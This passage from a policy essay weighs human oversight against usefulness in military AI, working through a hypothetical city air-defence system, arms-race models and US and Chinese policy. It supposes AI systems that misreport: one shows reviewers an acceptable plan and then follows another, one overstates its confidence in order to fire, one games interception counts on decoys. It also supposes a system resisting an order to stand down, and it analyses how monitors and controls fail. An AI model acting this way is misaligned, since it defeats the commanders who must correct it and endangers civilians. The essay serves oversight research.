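- It is in the eastern sector.
- Debris from the interception would not fall on the villages.
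- The authority lasts two hours and covers at most 40 interceptors.

The speed limit protects airliners and relief flights, which fly more slowly, even if the system classes them as hostile. When the two hours end, a person has to decide whether to renew the system's authority, and by then she may have heard of a ceasefire. If the system has learned to maximise interceptions, it can waste up to 40 interceptors on decoys before it needs her approval to continue.

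These limits weaken a city's missile defense only slightly if the command plans the renewals well. Suppose the system's authority runs out after forty shots and an officer takes ten seconds to renew it. If the system requests renewal only after the fortieth shot, it cannot fire during those ten seconds. With the timings used earlier, a missile remains within reach for 7.75 seconds after tracking ends, so the system cannot intercept any missile whose tracking ended in the first 2.25 seconds of the pause. If the system requests renewal after the thirtieth shot instead, the officer will usually have renewed its authority before the remaining ten shots are used.

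The speed limit weakens the defence much more in a large drone raid, because an officer has to approve fire at each slow drone and has too little time to do this for a hundred of them. The commander could also allow automatic fire at small objects that are away from the airport and flying below 300 metres, and accept some risk to light aircraft and helicopters.

Very tight limits can backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which restrictions that keep subordinates from doing their jobs lead them to find work-arounds their superiors may not know about. If the city's crews had to renew the authority every two minutes, they might start renewing it without looking.

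Limits contain harm even when nobody knows what objective a system has learned, as long as separate equipment enforces them. But they contain only harms that someone foresaw. If nobody tells the commander about the villages, she will not exclude them, and the system can keep dropping debris there while staying within every limit she has set.

Some proposed limits would also rule out useful systems. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* suggests limiting such weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, this rule would forbid automatic air defence over any inhabited city, so negotiators would have to decide whether it covers the ground below an interception.

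### Human choice at the mission level

Besides limiting what a system may do, a commander can also decide what it should achieve. Each evening, she could rank the hospital and the power station first and an empty industrial estate last, and require the system to save 200 interceptors for the following night. This causes no delay during the raid and prevents the system from setting the city's priorities by default.

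Feaver and Geers see a similar advantage in advance guidance for cyber defence, because it lets political leaders think about the results they want before a crisis begins. They also warn that it is hard to specify the right response to a situation one can barely imagine. Eisenhower's staff revised his instructions for more than a year, yet the final text did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces abroad. Burr notes that the commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons.

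A system may also pursue the wrong version of a well-chosen mission. If it learns "protect the hospital" as "let nothing hit the hospital building", it may drop debris on the ambulances queuing outside. Armies reduce misunderstandings between people with a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains the plan to the commander before carrying it out. The city's system could do the same by showing a map of where it expects debris to fall. The map would reveal an honest misunderstanding, but a system that conceals its failures could show an acceptable map and then follow a different plan.

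### Human judgement at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-moment approval is the least reliable safeguard in combat. He imagines soldiers who know only that someone has linked a threat to a white van. They can miss a real threat or kill innocent people, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should decide in advance how to balance these risks, because frightened and tired people will choose inconsistently.

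For the city, designers could calculate how certain the system must be before it fires. Suppose a missile that gets through kills three people on average and an airliner carries 150. If p is the probability that an object is a missile, firing saves lives on average only when

3p > 150(1 − p), so p > 0.98

The system can apply this rule in a fraction of a second, so the method does not slow it down. The method also prevents a crew from lowering the standard to 80% after a bad night.

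But the rule depends on the system estimating p accurately. If the system reports 99% for objects that are missiles only 90% of the time, each shot on average saves 2.7 lives and kills 15 people. A wrong objective could produce this error, because a system whose objective favors firing could fire more often by overstating p.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control during use, and suggests that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed. Running at that speed would make a city's defence useless against fast missiles, but a system that chooses buildings to bomb would lose little usefulness.

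Santoro answers a related objection by arguing that if a situation is too new for a well-trained model, one person under stress is unlikely to do better. This argument is less persuasive when the person has information the designers could not have used, because it did not yet exist or nobody had connected it to the system. Santoro would still have operators watch for changes in the system's overall pattern of behaviour.

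### Keeping irreversible acts for people

Limiting a system to actions that people can undo reduces the lasting damage it can cause. The city's system could sound sirens, move launchers and point radars by itself, but would need approval to fire at anything that might carry people. Feaver notes that engineers have been able to remove people entirely from the nuclear launch sequence for decades, but that every generation of leaders has considered this foolhardy.

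Requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse limits a system's usefulness least when the urgent actions are easy to reverse. Feaver and Geers observe that a cyber attack may do its damage before a commander can evaluate it, so defenders may need authority to respond automatically. Blocking malicious data is urgent, and a mistaken block usually does limited harm. A counterattack is harder to reverse, and defenders generally have more time to decide on one because they first have to find out who attacked them.

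Human approval is harder to require in air defence, because firing an interceptor is both urgent and irreversible. The city can leave decisions about slow aircraft to people, but doing so for every interception would bring back the delay that automation was meant to remove.

Several reversible steps can also add up to a result that nobody can reverse in time. If the system moves its launchers a little each night until none can cover the hospital, an officer who notices during a raid will not have time to move them back. Human planners have created similar problems. The National Security Archive reports that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, top US defence officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, but had not realised how far the air-defence plans depended on nuclear weapons.

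### Models from different suppliers

The city could buy two models from different companies and let the system fire automatically only when both classify an object as hostile. An officer would decide the other cases. Suppose each model mistakes one airliner in 1,000 for a missile. Both would mistake the same airliner for a missile one time in a million if their errors are independent, but one time in 2,000 if half of each model's errors are shared.

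The check also slows the system somewhat. If each model recognises 98% of missiles and their errors are independent, both recognise only about 96%. The other 4% go to an officer, who may have less than eight seconds to decide.

Research on software gives reasons to doubt that different systems fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor. In a million simulated cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions.

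Using two models can therefore catch a fault or strange goal that only one of them has, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong objective that they share. If both companies trained their models on the command's damage reports, both models may ignore the villages.

A second supplier also helps when the first has to be replaced. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own the software that routes tasks, enforces limits, keeps records and requires human approval, while commercial models only supply analysis. The state could then replace a model without rebuilding everything around it, and would plan in advance how to work with reduced capability if no replacement were ready. For the city, this would address the case where the system works well but nobody can change its goal. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.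 It would also be expensive, because the command would have to test each model and train its crews to work with either.

### AI help for human reviewers

Another system can help an officer find what she would otherwise overlook. Before she approves a plan for the night, it might warn her that a third of the interceptions would take place over villages and show her those interceptions on a map. She can check the warning herself, so this system does not need to be as trustworthy as one that makes decisions.

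In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of help on summaries of texts. In summaries that people had written to mislead, reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and reviewers with a model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. The criticisms helped substantially, but reviewers still missed most of the flaws. The experiment did not involve experts or time pressure, so its figures may not apply in a command post.

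Such tools may be most valuable for detecting patterns. Suppose the designers expected 10 of every 100 interceptions to occur over the villages. Chance variation would usually keep the number between 4 and 16. If a monitoring program counts 35, something has changed, even though each interception looked reasonable to the officer who approved it.

A second AI system can help staff check the main system's output by pointing out possible problems. This slows staff little when they review plans or past raids, but it is of little use in a decision that takes three seconds. False alarms also take up reviewers' attention. The helper may miss the same problems as the main system, or may have learned to raise only the criticisms that reviewers like. An officer who sees no warning may then check less carefully than she would have without the helper.

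### Refusal of unlawful orders

Armed forces train people to refuse illegal orders, and Feaver counts this training among the safeguards in the nuclear chain of command. Replacing those people with a fully obedient machine would remove that safeguard. Suppose a commander, furious after a raid, orders a city's air defense system to shoot down a medical helicopter. A system with rules about protected aircraft could refuse and send the order to another officer and a lawyer.

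Having a system refuse unlawful orders protects against people who misuse it much more than the other measures do. But it makes the system less useful whenever the system refuses a lawful order. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. It then refuses about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. A staff planning tomorrow's strikes may have time to review every refusal, but in air defence a wrong refusal could let a missile through.

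A misaligned system that can refuse unlawful orders can still pursue a wrong objective by lawful means, and its ability to refuse could make it harder to correct. During a raid, the city's system might treat an order to stand down as unlawful because people would die if it obeyed. Designers can reduce this danger by letting a system refuse orders to start using force, but not orders to stop, accept new limits or shut down.

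Someone also has to write the rules on what a system refuses to do. Wei and Shu describe the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance as evidence that a supplier's refusals can limit what a state may do. They want the state to control the rules on refusal. That would prevent a company from vetoing lawful operations, but it would give less protection against a government that wanted to give unlawful orders.

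### The usefulness–oversight frontier

A military choosing among these measures wants to know how much usefulness it must give up to keep a given level of oversight. For a given state of technology, let F(h) be the greatest usefulness of any available design that keeps human oversight at level h or higher. The curve of F(h) across all levels h is the *usefulness–oversight frontier*.

Nobody has published such a curve for a fielded system, so the numbers for the city are invented. Oversight is the share of engagements that a person could judge and correct in time. This measure ignores her other needs, such as independent information. Usefulness is the number of deaths the design prevents each month compared with human crews alone.

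| Design | Oversight | Deaths prevented, by the command's reports |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every shot | 95% | 20 |
| Automatic fire at fast missiles within limits, approval for the rest | 60% | 70 |
| Automatic fire at everything, with an officer able to veto | 30% | 65 |
| Automatic fire at everything, with almost no chance to intervene | 5% | 80 |

The design with a veto provides less oversight and saves fewer lives than automatic fire within limits. Among the other three designs, raising oversight from 5% to 60% means 10 more deaths a month, and raising it from 60% to 95% means another 50.

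Misalignment can change this tradeoff. Suppose the design with almost no oversight also causes 30 village deaths a month that the command's reports leave out, while the 60% design prevents such deaths by limiting debris. The unsupervised design then prevents only 50 deaths on net, and the command can have 60% oversight without giving up any usefulness. People disagree about whether oversight and usefulness support each other or conflict. In this example, they support each other up to 60% oversight and conflict beyond it, where officers no longer have time to approve every shot.

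A command moves along the frontier between usefulness and human control when it widens the sector for automatic fire, extends the authority from two hours to twelve, or adds another human approval. It shifts the frontier outward when it gains more of one without losing any of the other. A longer-range radar, for example, gives an officer more time for each missile, so the design with full approval might prevent 35 deaths instead of 20. Fibre-optic cables on Ukrainian and Russian drones similarly defeated jamming while keeping the pilot in control. Feaver considers spending on extra decision time among the wisest investments in nuclear command.

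Better identification equipment, more reliable monitoring tools and models that developers can correct quickly would also let militaries limit a system more tightly without making it less useful, or get more use from it under the same limits. This tradeoff can also get worse if the enemy discovers a weakness or crews forget how to work without the system.

Because no single measure covers every failure, the best starting point for the city is probably to combine several. The system would fire automatically at fast missiles, within limits on area, time and number. An officer would decide whether to fire at slow aircraft, and a monitoring program would count what happens over the villages.

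| Measure | Main loss of usefulness | Failure it prevents | Misalignment that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Little adaptation outside the task | A wrong goal with wide access | Gaming within the task |
| Limits on area, time, target and force | Threats outside the limits wait for approval | Harm beyond the limits | A wrong goal whose harm stays within them |
| Human choice of mission | Planning time before the raid | Wrong priorities | A misreading of the mission |
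| Judgement at the design stage | No use of late information | Inconsistent choices under stress | False certainty about targets |
| Irreversible acts kept for people | Delay in urgent cases | A permanent mistake made by the system alone | Reversible steps that add up |
| Models from different suppliers | Expense, and delay when they disagree | Errors peculiar to one model | A wrong goal that the models share |
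| AI help for reviewers | False alarms | Problems people would overlook | Problems the helper misses or leaves out |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Lawful orders refused by mistake | Unlawful use by people | A wrong goal pursued lawfully |

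## How rivalry between states changes the choice

The best design for the city also depends on the attacker's capabilities. If the attacker plans its raids with AI, human crews lose more people, and the command may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. A state can therefore field a system it distrusts because it sees its rival's system as the greater threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would kill 1,000 of the city's people if human crews ran the defence and 600 if an AI system ran it as intended. If the system has learned a wrong objective, 5,000 people die. Let q be the probability that the objective is wrong. The AI system saves lives on average only when

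600(1 − q) + 5,000q < 1,000, so q < 9%

If the enemy starts planning its raids with AI, human crews would lose 3,000 people and a working AI defence 1,000, while a misaligned one would still lose 5,000. The limit on q rises to 50%, so a command that would have refused a system with a 20% chance of a wrong objective now accepts it, even though the system itself has not improved.

The fear that the enemy has such AI may also be mistaken. If the chance is only 20%, the limit on misalignment risk is about 17%, and a planner who assumes the enemy certainly has it will accept three times that risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the first atomic bomb. Some of its designers worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was improbable and went ahead, partly because the US government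 did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

### The trade-off in the US strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to AI in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "we must accept" that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He then ordered the department's AI office to measure how quickly its main projects deploy and to report the results every month.

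Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. This could mean either that testing is a blocker or that testing should face fewer blockers. He wanted officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he let a new board waive any requirement not set by law.

The memorandum compares two risks without estimating either. It does not define alignment, as CNAS points out, although the department's AI office elsewhere defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. "Imperfect alignment" could therefore mean an assistant that flatters its users or a weapon that has learned the wrong target. Hegseth's judgement is easy to accept for a system that orders spare parts, but for the city's air defence, whether he is right depends on whether q is closer to 5% or 50%, and nobody can tell that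 from reports on the speed of deployment. The only test of model behaviour he ordered was a benchmark for "objectivity", by which he meant truthful answers free of ideological tuning. The public text does not mention human oversight, though the memorandum also has classified annexes.

Analysts disagree about whether the countries are in an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as one, though that may no longer be true. A CNAS commentary (2019) saw a greater danger in believing there is a race, because that belief could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems. If that is right, a government that tells its whole defence department to think in terms of a race increases the danger, whatever its rivals are doing.

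### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster harms all the teams equally.

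A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, even a very capable team can lose to one that drops its precautions.

Take two states that know each other's capabilities. State A has 0.8, state B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − 0.2. B's AI would then work with a probability of about s − 0.2, and that is also what the gamble is worth to B. If B lets A win, B gets half of s. B therefore stays out of the race only when

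s − 0.2 ≤ 0.5s, so s ≤ 0.4

A chooses a safety level of 0.4, wins, and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Without a rival, A would have chosen complete safety. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. At full enmity, A's safety level would be 0.2 and the risk 80%. If enmity were 0.2 or less, A would choose complete safety.

If each state knows only its own capability, the equations give A a safety level of 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, and the risk is 47%. A takes more risk than this when it can see that B is just behind. If A could see that B's capability was only 0.1, it would take every precaution.

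Averaged over all the capabilities that two states could have, with µ = 1, the equations give these risks of disaster:

| What the states know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and complete ignorance is indeed the safest case. But states normally know something about themselves, and at the lower enmity they are safer if they also know about each other. Skill matters too, and raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risks at full enmity to 0%, 33% and 42%. With five rivals instead of two, and µ at 1, all three risks are at least 80%.

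The model describes a single prize, whereas armed forces field many systems over many years. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but many military failures mainly hurt the side that caused them, as when a battery shoots down an aircraft from its own side. If A's failure harmed only A, and left B as well off as if B had won, B would have less reason to gamble because it could wait for A to fail. With the same capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, A could raise its safety to 0.8 before B tried to overtake it, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. In this model, rivalry is much more dangerous when a careless state's failure also harms others.

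### What later models add

In the 2013 model, the state with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety raises the chance of victory more. The risk is lower when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races. States that discover a wide gap in capability compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut back sharply on safety.

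A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states choosing between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A state that is far behind waits, because taking the risk would not save it. A state that is only moderately hostile to the leader also waits. But a more hostile state that is close enough to have a chance will take the risk, and this may push the leader to take more risk too.

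People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified game between individuals, so it cannot show how a defence ministry would decide, but it suggests that a state's confidence in its lead affects how careful it is.

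Even so, a race is not inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, while knowledge of how to make it safe grows at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety knowledge. In the simplest version, where the risk is constant, both do better by holding back if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5% a year.

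The firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer stable once the risk is high, because a firm then gains by slowing down. In between, the firms may race or hold back, and each races if it expects the other to. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which also makes holding back harder.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about trust between rival firms. Each firm can stop racing for good, and when the danger is high, each would stop if it knew the other would. But both can race until disaster if news that one has stopped travels slowly, or if each thinks the other may be too irrational ever to stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

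Fudenberg and Koh think that both models might also apply to the United States and China. Unlike a firm, a state that holds back may lose a war and not just profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the reasons for racing into impatience for the benefits, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. An agreement between states would not remove all the pressure, because even a state with no rival might deploy a system early to get the benefits sooner.

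### Safer technology that goes into speed

Better safety research does not always make rivals safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how developers who learn to build safer systems may use the improvement to build more powerful ones, leaving the risk unchanged. Economists call this *risk compensation*.

Suppose a targeting system can handle 100 targets a day with a 5% yearly risk of a serious failure, or 200 targets a day with a 20% risk. A breakthrough cuts these risks to 1% and 5%. A state that was willing to accept a 5% risk moves from 100 targets to 200, and its risk stays at 5%. A more reckless state was already handling 200 targets, the most its equipment allows, so its risk falls from 20% to 5%. The breakthrough therefore reduces risk only for the more reckless state.

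The modelers think a safety breakthrough is unlikely to raise the total risk, because that would require quite restrictive assumptions. But it could easily weaken human oversight. The longer-range radar that gives the city's officer more time for each missile also lets the command defend a larger area with the same officer. The command may do this if it fears that the enemy is doing the same, and the officer will then have no more time per missile than she had with the old radar.

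### "Technology Roulette"

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, accepted the reasons for seeking military superiority but argued that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger military may deter attacks, but deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because nobody decides to have one. Danzig expected complex and opaque technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects, and he expected the US military to lose control of some of what it created.

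Other countries would soon copy the technology, often with less money for safety and less interest in safety. A lead could therefore increase the danger to the United States even if its own forces were careful. Suppose an American system has a 1% chance each year of an accident that also harms other countries, and nine other states field versions with a 3% chance each. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 25%. Halving the American risk would lower that total by less than half a percentage point, while helping the other nine states reduce theirs from 3% to 2% would lower it to about 17%.

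This is why Danzig wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems. He also recommended planning for accidents and designing systems so that people can recover from failures, because it may be impossible to restore control once a military depends on a technology.

Danzig thought keeping humans in the loop was of "little and declining benefit". The review of the site in Minab supports him, but his claim is too broad for work where a person has time and independent information. Even there, a reviewer can help prevent accidents only in her own side's system, not in another country's.

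### Whether trust is a military advantage

The most direct reply to Hegseth's trade-off is that a system nobody can rely on gives little advantage. CNAS expects the country that can deploy systems it trusts to gain the decisive edge. A commander who has to recheck every output gains little speed, and an agency that fears its cyber agent will keep it off the internet, where it would be most useful. On this view, a government that wants to win should invest in alignment out of self-interest.

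An enemy can also exploit a wrong objective. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that opponents will feed false data to autonomous systems and manipulate their behaviour, making reliance on them a weakness. If the enemy discovered that the city's system fires at decoys to raise its count of interceptions, it would send more decoys. If this raised the deaths under a misaligned system from 5,000 to 15,000, the highest acceptable probability of a wrong objective against an enemy with AI would fall from 50% to 14%.

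Self-interest works this way only if the state knows how reliable its system is. A commander who wrongly trusts a system gains as much speed as one whose trust is justified, at least until conditions change. If the city commander's reports left out the deaths in the villages, she would not pay for better alignment because she would not know she needed it. CNAS sees a similar weakness among developers, who gain commercially from trustworthy products but find it hard to move scarce staff and computing power away from immediate competition. Some developers do hold systems back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competitors, but only after finding the problem in its own tests.

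A military that comes to trust its systems may supervise them less. That may be reasonable if the trust is based on good evidence. But if it is based on a long run of satisfactory reports, the state has lost a safeguard without becoming safer.

### Whether rivals want each other to keep control

If Danzig is right, each state benefits from its enemy's safeguards. That shared interest led the United States and the Soviet Union to sign an agreement in 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its precautions against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once about an incident that could cause a nuclear war. Neither had to reveal how its safeguards worked or limit its arsenal.

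A state has less interest in the reliability of a rival's AI when a failure would harm only the rival. A state at war may be pleased if the enemy's air defence wastes its interceptors or shoots at its own aircraft, and may try to cause this. But it has good reason to care when the enemy's system could misread an exercise as an attack, release a cyber weapon that spreads, or keep firing after a ceasefire. States could therefore agree more easily on safeguards for nuclear warning and for stopping a weapon than on general reliability standards.

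### What Chinese officers and officials say about control

A third reply to the case for speed is that authoritarian leaders also fear losing command, perhaps more than elected leaders do. The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders are unlikely to want a weapon that could disobey them. If they refuse to field systems they can't control, the United States has less reason to rush.

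Chinese writers disagree about how far to trust machines. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds and wanted to prepare for it. In 2018 an executive of the state arms manufacturer Norinco predicted that future battlefields would have no human fighters. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many of these experts, however, thought that technical problems such as poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing stood in the way of military AI, and some questioned whether commanders could trust the results.

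These articles are better evidence than official statements, because the writers were criticising their own side's readiness. But the writers are researchers who do not decide what the army buys, and the articles predate today's frontier models. According to CNAS, as Chinese language models have improved, the Chinese military has looked for ways to use them throughout its command and intelligence systems. So doubts about reliability have not stopped adoption, although they may have slowed it or kept it to lower-risk tasks.

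Officially, China favours human control. In a 2021 position paper, it called on states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in a 2022 paper for UN talks, China described autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they have every feature on a list, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with an off switch would not meet that definition, even if nobody had time to use the switch.

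Fear of losing command does not necessarily protect human oversight at every level. Chinese military publications have for years carried complaints about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders or deal with surprises. A leadership that distrusts its officers may prefer software that carries out its orders exactly. The leadership would keep control at the top, but the crew of an air-defence battery, for example, would lose the ability to question what the system was doing. If the software had learned a wrong objective, the leadership would have removed from oversight the people most likely to notice.

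Soviet history is a partial test of whether rivalry pushes states to give up human oversight. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could retaliate. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that they considered a fully automatic system for launching a nuclear counterattack and rejected it. The system they built, called Perimeter, left the final decision to a few duty officers in a bunker. Even under great pressure, an authoritarian government left the decision to launch to people, though these officers would have had very little information or time.

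This evidence supports a limited form of the argument. Chinese leaders probably don't want AI to start a nuclear war or ignore their orders, so an American planner should not assume that China will drop every safeguard. But the planner has much less reason to expect them to give operators enough time and information to supervise conventional weapons.

### Proposals for mutual restraint

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for restraint, but AI systems are much harder to inspect than warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* expresses doubt that the time has come for a comparable treaty on AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. It points instead to *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what a state may own. Danzig proposed several such measures,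 including agreed ways to report accidents and common plans for dealing with them.

Such measures are modest, but they address a problem found in the race models. If two countries told each other about failures of their autonomous weapons, each would learn that the other's systems were less reliable than it had feared, and would have less reason to rush. But a state would hesitate to report a failure that its enemy could exploit, so it might describe what happened without revealing how to reproduce it.

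States might also prove some things about their AI systems without publishing them. CNAS describes cryptographic methods that let a developer make checkable claims about a model's training data and process. A government could use these to give other countries credible assurances. But the methods only verify training, and a model trained in an approved way could still pursue the wrong objectives. They also can't show whether a commander has switched off the requirement for human approval.

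Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a much harsher approach in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain sole dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, just as a nuclear attacker expects retaliation. The threat might discourage states from racing for a decisive lead. It would have little effect on ordinary military systems, which give no state dominance by themselves. It could also encourage states to hide their projects, and hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

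### When rivalry erodes oversight

Rivalry is most likely to erode oversight when states can't see each other's safeguards. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but not whether an air-defence battery waits for an officer's approval before firing. A state that requires approval can't easily prove it, so its rival may assume it doesn't and drop its own requirement. Once both have dropped it, neither gains much over the other, but a state that restores it alone may fall behind, as in Christiano's story.

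The expected length of a war affects both the value of a small lead and how much an army can learn. If planners think the first few hours will decide the outcome, they have reason to give up oversight for a slight gain in speed, and the army may discover a hidden flaw in an AI system only when it is too late to fix. In a long war, an army can find a flaw, correct it and still win.

Ukraine has fought for its survival for years against a larger enemy that uses similar drones, yet its pilots still choose the targets. Intense rivalry therefore leaves in place a human check that has almost no military drawback, but it threatens checks that require giving up something important, like an officer's approval of every shot in a large raid.

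When harm spreads to everyone, each state is tempted to be careless because others bear part of the harm, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the states also have a reason to agree on precautions. That reason probably outweighs the temptation when the danger is plain to both governments and each can see what the other does, which was roughly the position of the nuclear powers by 1971. Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI systems are, and they can hide most of what they do with them.

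Rivalry may even strengthen oversight when a failure quickly and visibly harms the state that caused it. A military that keeps shooting down its own aircraft is helping its enemy, so its commanders have a strong reason to find the cause. Rivalry does not create this pressure when nobody reports the failure or when its victims live in enemy territory.

Rivalry is not always the reason a state gives up oversight. No Iranian AI system forced the United States to hurry the review of the site in Minab. A government that blames rivalry for such a decision may have put the pressure on itself.

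## Who decides how much oversight is kept

The US Department of Defense largely decides for itself how much human oversight its AI systems need. It writes the rules for autonomous weapons, reviews its own weapons under them and can waive the reviews. In 2026 one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, tried to hold it to two further limits, and the dispute went to court. Governments have argued about common limits at the United Nations for more than a decade.

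### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control.

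A commander can therefore exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch a system on. If the officer in charge of the hypothetical city's air defence authorises automatic fire at fast objects in the eastern sector for two hours, she has arguably exercised judgement over every shot, even though she saw none of them in advance. This is why the directive does not require a person in the loop. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

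The directive requires a system to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Trained operators must also be able to understand the system's controls and switch its functions off.

Three senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, it is reviewed again by the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. All four belong to the department whose forces want the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

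A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive gives no numerical test for a substantial difference. The lack of one matters little for a missile whose software changes every few years, but it matters more for a system built on a commercial language model, which could change several times a year.

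### Systems that need no senior review

Many of the systems described so far would avoid this review if US forces used them.

| System | Likely status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a target its pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Air defence of a base that fires at missiles while an officer can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No |
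| The same air defence when nobody could stop it in time | Autonomous weapon without effective supervision | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets for people to approve | Probably not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |
| AI agent that attacks computer networks | Cyber capability | The directive does not apply |

The air defence exemption covers only fire at objects, not people, to protect "installations with personnel" from sudden or massed attacks. It is unclear whether a whole city would count as an installation.

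The exemption also requires an operator who can intervene before the system does unacceptable damage. When six missiles arrive together, the city's officer may have about 1.3 seconds for each. If the command counts her as a supervisor anyway, the system could avoid the review even though she can't intervene in time.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This could bring some targeting software under the directive. Otherwise, officials could scrutinise a small armed drone more closely than the software that chooses targets for an entire campaign.

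### Whether the reviewers would find a wrong objective

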